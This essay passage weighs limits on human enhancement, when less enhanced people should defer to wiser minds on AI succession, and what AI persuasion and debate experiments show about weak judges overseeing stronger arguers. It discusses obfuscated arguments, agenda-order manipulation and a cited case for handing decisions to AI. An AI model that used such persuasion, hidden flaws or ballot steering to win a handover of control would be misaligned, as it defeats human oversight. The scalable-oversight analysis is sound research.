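In late 2026, no country had a law that explicitly permitted heritable editing, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). South Africa's health research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025 after experts raised concerns, and a national meeting in October 2026 reached no decision. Donrich Thaldar, a legal scholar there, proposed treating heritable editing as part of the constitutional right to make reproductive choices.

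### How hard a test was it?

This record is better than one would expect from Hanson's and Stocker's arguments. There is no world government, yet He Jiankui went to prison, China tightened its law, and the head of a company that wants to edit embryos is asking for permission first. Governments can apparently restrain a technology when most of them have their own reasons to dislike it.

The temptation to edit embryos has been weak, however. Most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can already use IVF and test their embryos. When both parents carry cystic fibrosis, for instance, each embryo has a 75 per cent chance of being free of the disease. The Stanford law professor Hank Greely thinks that editing would help only a very small fraction of people. An enhancement that helped its users decide who controls the future would attract far more interest, including from governments.

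The case for the present limit also rests heavily on safety, and it will weaken if the technique improves. *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (Hurt, 2026) describes an experiment at Columbia University in which researchers changed single letters of DNA in human embryos and detected no damage to the chromosomes. The researchers still call clinical use premature, and nobody can yet check every cell of an embryo without destroying it. But each advance strengthens the argument for lifting the ban. During a long reflection, enhancement would become more dangerous as it became more effective. An intelligence treatment that worked poorly might harm a few volunteers, but one that worked very well could put them beyond anyone's control. Governments that had agreed to wait only until enhancement was safe for its users would therefore allow it just when it became most dangerous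 to everyone else.

National bans also leave gaps. The law professor Alta Charo told NPR that she worries about "genome-editing tourism", in which people travel to countries with looser rules. UA.News reports in *Японія запровадить покарання за репродуктивне редагування геному* (2026) that Tsutomu Sawai of Hiroshima University called for international coordination for the same reason. If each of 195 countries independently has a 99 per cent chance of keeping a strict ban for the next ten years, the chance that all of them do is about 14 per cent. A country without a strict ban would be a manageable problem if it produced a few edited babies, but might not be if it produced a few thousand greatly enhanced minds.

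He Jiankui's case is also weak evidence about secret breaches. He wanted the credit and announced the twins himself, after they were born. Someone who enhanced themselves to gain power would have strong reason to keep it secret.

The three organisations want a moratorium of ten years. National bans can last longer, but a later legislature can repeal them. A ban reconsidered once a decade would be reconsidered a thousand times during a reflection of ten thousand years. If it had a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each decision, its chance of surviving them all would be about 37 per cent.

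### The power to stop

Enforcers are most likely to pass the fourth test while enhancement still depends on things they can seize. Producing an edited child takes a fertility clinic, trained staff and a pregnancy, and then about eighteen years before the child can vote. An upload that wanted more votes would need only computers, and could make a hundred copies of itself before an inspector arrived. Limits would therefore be most likely to work if people agreed on them before anyone was far ahead, and restricted copying and large gains in intelligence before slower methods.

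If someone seriously breached the limits on enhancement, the less enhanced would have to overpower a person who could outthink them, or hope that the offender chose to stop. Only a very powerful authority could stop the offender for them, and it would need enough force to defeat any enhanced group, whatever the group's values. It could just as easily use that force against people who had understood something true, or refuse to carry out a verdict it disliked. Anyone who feared that the enhanced would decide AI succession alone would have the same reason to fear the authority.

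## Can, and should, less enhanced people overrule more enhanced ones?

Even a trusted authority would have to know when to overrule enhanced people. If enhancement makes people wiser, their disagreement with everyone else may be a sign that everyone else is mistaken. Similarly, amateurs who disagree with a grandmaster about a chess move wouldn't settle it by a vote, because the grandmaster is more likely to be right.

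### The case for letting the wiser decide

Deferring to more enhanced people makes most sense if careful reflection leads nearly everyone to the same accurate values, because it would then matter little that the enhanced got there first. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, examines this hope. For it to come true, most people with power would have to correctly work out what makes the future good and want to act on it. In that case, even a global dictator might bring about an excellent future, because the dictator would eventually learn what was good and start to care about it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this.

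There is some reason to expect enhanced people to agree more, since they should have fewer false beliefs and make fewer mistakes. Two people who argue about euthanasia may want the same things and disagree only about what would happen if it were legal. Other disputes come from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people would agree enough. People today agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. Once everybody has plenty of both, people will have to decide what to use them for, and their goals may differ greatly. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views have had little chance to diverge. Enhancement would let them reflect much more, and their views could end up very far apart.

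MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument depends on whether there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone wants. If there are, enhanced people might discover them, but the truths could seem so bizarre that most people wouldn't want to act on them. If there aren't, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such choices "free parameters" and see no reason why different people would settle them all in the same way.

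It probably matters who enhances themselves first. If there are no independent moral truths, the first to do so would impose their own way of settling the free parameters on everyone else. If there are such truths, the enhanced might be right about AI succession and still fail to convince anyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

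### Are strange conclusions a reason to refuse?

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that they are not. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of a blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought. The essay recommends giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that do moral philosophy and change their values in response to it, once people have tested them and have strong evidence that they aren't scheming. This amounts to a form of AI succession, but several of the arguments would apply equally well to enhanced humans.

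One argument is that values will change enormously over long periods unless somebody locks them in, along with any mistakes they contain. If the values of the far future will seem alien anyway, they might as well result from good reasoning rather than from whatever ideas spread most easily. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to freeze present values, but a weaker one to someone who accepts change and wants it slow enough for people to follow.

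Bentham's Bulldog also argues that people have reason to do what they would want if they reflected more. Suppose a woman is about to drink something she doesn't know is poisoned. She would put the glass down if she knew, so she has reason to put it down now. By the same reasoning, if a wiser version of her would favour AI succession, she has reason to favour it now.

The poison example is convincing because the woman already wants to live and is only mistaken about what is in the glass. An enhancement might instead change what she wants. If a brain treatment would make her crave paint, that wouldn't give her a reason to drink paint today. Before she defers to her enhanced self, she needs to know whether the enhancement corrected her mistakes or changed what she wants.

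According to Bentham's Bulldog, people could find out whether a conclusion was objectively right by asking the AI, once they had checked that it was good at philosophy, for example by surveying professional philosophers and designing philosophy benchmarks. Philosophers could probably tell whether an enhanced delegate was good at spotting bad arguments. But they disagree about the most important moral questions, so they couldn't grade her answers to those, and their tests might not distinguish a wise delegate from a merely brilliant one.

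The essay points out that people already hand over power when they elect representatives, and that few object to denying children the vote. But voters can dismiss a representative at the next election, and children grow up and get the vote. People who deferred to the enhanced on an irreversible handover would have neither remedy.

### How much authority does a wiser self have?

Carlsmith's imagined galaxy-sized self, "galaxy Joe", is a test of how far anyone should defer to someone more enhanced. Galaxy Joe favors creating a strange world of light and mirrors over one of happy puppies, and warns that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculously severe mistake. When Carlsmith asks whether the strange world is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is "no". By assumption, Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced him.

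Carlsmith doesn't think this settles the matter. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too still has to decide whether to read it. If he does, he will think the book helped him see more clearly, but he would think that even if it had brainwashed him.

Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves have only the authority that people choose to give them. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to reject that self. Carlsmith would be strongly inclined to trust the early reports of the exploring copies he imagines. His confidence would fade as the copies grew stranger, and eventually he would have to decide whether to trust them, because nothing more he could learn would settle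 the question.

If Carlsmith is right, an enhanced delegate can't win an argument by saying, "You would agree with me if you were like me." Even if that's true, other people don't have to let it decide the matter. But this doesn't give unenhanced people any special authority over her. Carlsmith is also discussing a theory on which all value depends on people's attitudes. If that theory is false, the delegate may have discovered a moral truth, and people who rejected it would be making a mistake, however freely they chose.

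Some people think this uncertainty favours deference. If reflection leads everyone to the same place, those who hold on to their present convictions will miss out. If it doesn't, no outcome is better than another, so they lose nothing by following reflection anyway. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Gloor rejects the second half of this argument because people with firm convictions stand to lose whatever those convictions are about.

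### When the stakes should change the answer

Whether to defer also depends on what happens if the advice is wrong. The delegate from the earlier discussion of reversal judges succession correctly nine times in ten, unless enhancement has captured her, in which case she always favours it. An unenhanced judge who initially thinks succession is as likely to be right as wrong hears her recommend it and must decide whether to follow her advice.

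| How much worse it is to hand over wrongly than to wait wrongly | Confidence the judge needs | Highest chance of capture she can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | Anything short of certainty |
| Three times as bad | 75% | 23% |
| Ten times as bad | 91% | None, because even an uncaptured delegate gives her only 90% |

If the delegate recommends a small trial that people can cancel, wrongly accepting and wrongly refusing might be about equally bad, and the judge should usually take the advice. If the delegate recommends an irreversible handover, the judge may be right to refuse even though the delegate is much more likely to know the answer. But if delay exposed humanity to some other disaster, wrongly waiting could be the worse mistake, and the judge should then be more willing to defer.

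The two sides might also avoid the question by dividing the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine most people turning the Milky Way into a familiar sort of utopia while a minority of total utilitarians takes all the other galaxies within reach. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that humans keep the solar system and let reflective AI systems decide what happens almost everywhere else. Neither side would need to prove the other wrong, and most people care much less about distant galaxies than about Earth. But the weaker side would have to trust the stronger one to respect the border, and the deal wouldn't satisfy people who object to what happens in the other side's share. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that most people might be horrified if the best use of space turned out to resemble a vast population of lives barely worth living.

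### How persuasive could the enhanced be?

People who keep the decision for themselves will still want to hear from the enhanced, and may find what they say very hard to resist. Nobody can yet measure how persuasive enhanced humans would be, but researchers have compared AI systems with some very persuasive ordinary humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 15 minutes with a human or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

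The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public. They beat the best performers from a large online persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. They also beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Among participants who had initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

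In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years.

Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to have come from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI systems write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far it moved people well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, as the correlation between the share of a partner's claims that were false and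 participants' sense that the partner had made things up was only 0.05.

A long reflection could therefore require enhanced speakers to keep to human length and speed. That would probably help against someone who thinks like an ordinary person but types a thousand times faster, but it might not help against someone who thinks much better, since she could spend a year choosing fifty words. The participants in these experiments didn't talk to anyone who thinks that much better than people do.

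Making judges wait a year between the last speech and the vote could also help, because much of the effect of any one conversation might disappear. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their first three experiments again five to ten months later. AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But the effect of good arguments could fade along with that of bad ones, and the enhanced could keep talking during that year unless something stopped them. The participants were also volunteers chatting with strangers about ordinary policies. They might have been more careful, or more easily frightened, if the future of humanity had been at stake.

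### Can a weaker judge find the truth?

One remedy for a persuasive speaker is an equally persuasive opponent. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed using this idea to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. The judge doesn't have to find the flaws in an argument, because the opposing system has an incentive to point them out. The proposal rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

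Early results were mixed. Khan and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a text that the judges couldn't see, and debates between stronger AI systems helped the judges. When a single adviser argued for an assigned answer instead, stronger advisers made the judges less accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the debaters had no information the judges lacked, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered on their own. This last finding is more worrying, because an enhanced delegate's advantage over an unenhanced judge might come more from ability than from private information.

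More recent experiments have used human judges. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with strong views about COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical, to judge whether scientific claims were true. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half to start with a relevant misconception. The table shows how often the judges were right before and after hearing from the AI systems.

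| Experiment | What the judges heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Two opposed debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser, randomly assigned a side | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two opposed debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser, assigned either side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two opposed debaters, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |

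Debate helped judges in both experiments, but a lone adviser did not. When Rahman and colleagues had a lone adviser argue against a judge's answer, judges who were right were persuaded to give it up about half the time, and judges who were wrong about three times in four. The truth therefore had some advantage even without an opposing adviser. But if an enhanced delegation argued for succession unopposed, the decision would still depend on judges who often abandon correct answers.

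The improvements are small. Judges would be right half the time by guessing, so 57.6 per cent accuracy is a weak basis for an irreversible decision. People may also defer to a speaker they expect to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that an AI system was correct most of the time. Giving people arguments for both answers brought no overall benefit, although it helped when the system was wrong. In a second study, participants who checked the system's answers online became more confident in those answers even when they were false. Judges who knew which side most of the enhanced favoured might make the same mistake, so it would be better not to tell them.

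Discussion among the judges did not improve their accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Groups of people who talked after the debate were right 63.0 per cent of the time before talking and 62.2 per cent after. AI judges did worse when they had to reach a consensus. In panels of copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a correct answer than an incorrect one, while the opposite was true in panels of different models. People may not behave like AI models, but these results give some support to secret ballots and to judges with different backgrounds.

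The gap in ability matters too. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate worked best for a given skill gap, but every method worked less well as the stronger system improved. Judges who could oversee delegates after three enhancements might therefore be unable to oversee them after thirty.

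### No answer key

All of these judges assessed AI arguers on questions with known answers. Researchers could conclude that debate helped because they could look up whether each claim was true, but nobody could check a decision about AI succession this way.

Adding more judges wouldn't solve this. If each of 101 judges independently has a 57.6 per cent chance of being right, a majority will be right about 94 per cent of the time. If each has a 41.3 per cent chance, as Carro and colleagues' judges did at the start, a majority will be right only about 4 per cent of the time. A large panel amplifies its members' slight tendency towards truth or error, and without an answer key they can't find out which tendency they have.

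Judges could practise on questions whose answers can later be checked. For example, enhanced advocates might argue about how an unfinished experiment will turn out, and the judges could see how often they picked the right side. This would show whether they could follow enhanced people's arguments about facts, but not whether they could recognise a good argument about whether digital minds should inherit the galaxy, particularly if enhancement had changed the advocates' sympathies without affecting their scientific judgement.

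### Advocates without votes

Less enhanced people might get much of the benefit of enhanced minds by taking their advice without giving them authority. Enhanced people could argue both sides of a question, as barristers do, while less enhanced people made the final decision by vote. Each side would look for mistakes that the voters couldn't find themselves.

The experiments suggest some rules. The teams should write at the same length and at a human pace. They should submit their arguments at the same time, as Carro and colleagues' debaters did, because an earlier study suggested that the second speaker has an advantage. Each team should also argue both sides. Suppose Team A argues for succession before fifty panels and against it before another fifty. If Team A wins 70 per cent of the time on both sides, the panels are mostly responding to its skill. If the case for succession wins 70 per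 cent of the time whichever team presents it, the panels are responding to something in the case, though the reason could be a weakness that all the panels share.

Debate needs real opponents, and enhancement might not leave any. If every enhanced person has come to favour succession, those assigned to argue against it may not look very hard for the best objection. A cash prize motivated champion debaters, but it might not motivate someone who believes that losing the argument would save a trillion lives. The organisers would do better to find advocates who had enhanced themselves differently, or less, and still sincerely disagreed.

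### Arguments in checkable steps

The judges could also require enhanced people to break their arguments into steps that an ordinary person can check. That would let people use reasoning they could never have produced, as a student can verify a proof that took a mathematician ten years to find.

An opponent makes checking a long argument far more practical. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who reads 50 at random has a 5 per cent chance of coming across the mistake. If an opponent can say which step is wrong, the judge has to read only that one. But a clever enough speaker can write what researchers call an obfuscated argument, whose flaw is so well hidden that an honest opponent can't find it either. In their survey of earlier work, Carro and colleagues mention a recursive form of debate, proposed in a theoretical paper, that is designed to reduce this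 problem.

An argument can also fail even if the judge would accept each of its steps. If it has twenty independent steps and she is 97 per cent sure of each, she should be only about 54 per cent sure that all twenty are right. Enhanced advocates could ask her to accept the steps one at a time and never mention this combined probability.

The free parameters cause a different difficulty, because the steps that set them can't be checked at all. For example, the claim that a mind running a thousand times faster than a human one has a thousand times as much welfare each year assumes that welfare should be measured by the time the mind experiences rather than by the calendar. People have to choose between these measures, though the claim looks like arithmetic. A fair procedure would label every such step as a choice and leave it to the judges. But the enhanced would understand the argument best,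 so they would be best able to either identify these choices or hide them.

### Waiting until the judges understand

Another rule would postpone the verdict until the judges understood the reasons for it, so that nobody voted for something merely because a brilliant person seemed sure of it. Each judge should be able to explain the case to someone who hasn't heard it, answer an objection she hasn't been prepared for, and apply the reasoning to a new example. Reciting the reasons wouldn't be enough, since people can memorise an argument without understanding it.

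Carro and colleagues ran a modest version of the last of these tests. Some judges heard a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, about as often as judges who were asked about the claim they had heard debated, but this result was not strong enough to rule out luck. It remains unclear whether people learn much from a debate that they can apply to other questions.

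The rule would slow the judges down, but a long reflection has time for that. It would also exclude any conclusion the judges could never understand. The Sumerian priest might eventually grasp online privacy if someone told him that a stranger could read every clay tablet he had ever touched, sell copies to his rivals, and use them to predict what he would do next. It might take him years, and he would need a teacher. If only enhanced people understood the subject, they would be the teachers, and they would choose the examples, decide which objections deserved an answer, and know which students tended to agree with them. The judges could hire teachers from both sides, but a student who had spent ten years learning enhanced people's concepts might struggle to think without those concepts.

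### Who writes the question?

Under all of these rules, enhanced people could still have a lot of influence without voting. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if both sides have equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could tilt the result by deciding which positions it will argue for. Enhanced advocates would have the same power if they chose which proposals to defend seriously.

The order of votes alone can decide the result. Suppose there are three options: humans stay in control, humans and AI systems share control, or AI systems take over. The voters divide into three equal groups.

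| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Humans | Shared | AI |
| Moderate | Shared | AI | Humans |
| Decisive | AI | Humans | Shared |

Suppose two thirds of the voters prefer human control to shared control, two thirds prefer shared control to AI control, and two thirds prefer AI control to human control. If they first vote between human control and shared control, human control wins but then loses to AI control. If they first vote between human control and AI control, AI control wins but then loses to shared control. An enhanced adviser who knew the voters well could therefore get the result she wanted by recommending an order for the votes, even if everyone voted honestly.

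Wording can also affect the result. A clerk could describe succession as "ending the human monopoly on government" or "abolishing human self-government" and defend either phrase as accurate. The organisers could give each version to half of the voters and put off the decision if the results differed. They could also draw lots for the order of the votes, or ask people to rank all the options at once, which would at least show if no option beat both of the others.

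Less enhanced people could take over the agenda and write the ballot themselves. But they could then list only the options they had thought of, and the option they would like best might be one that only an enhanced person could suggest.
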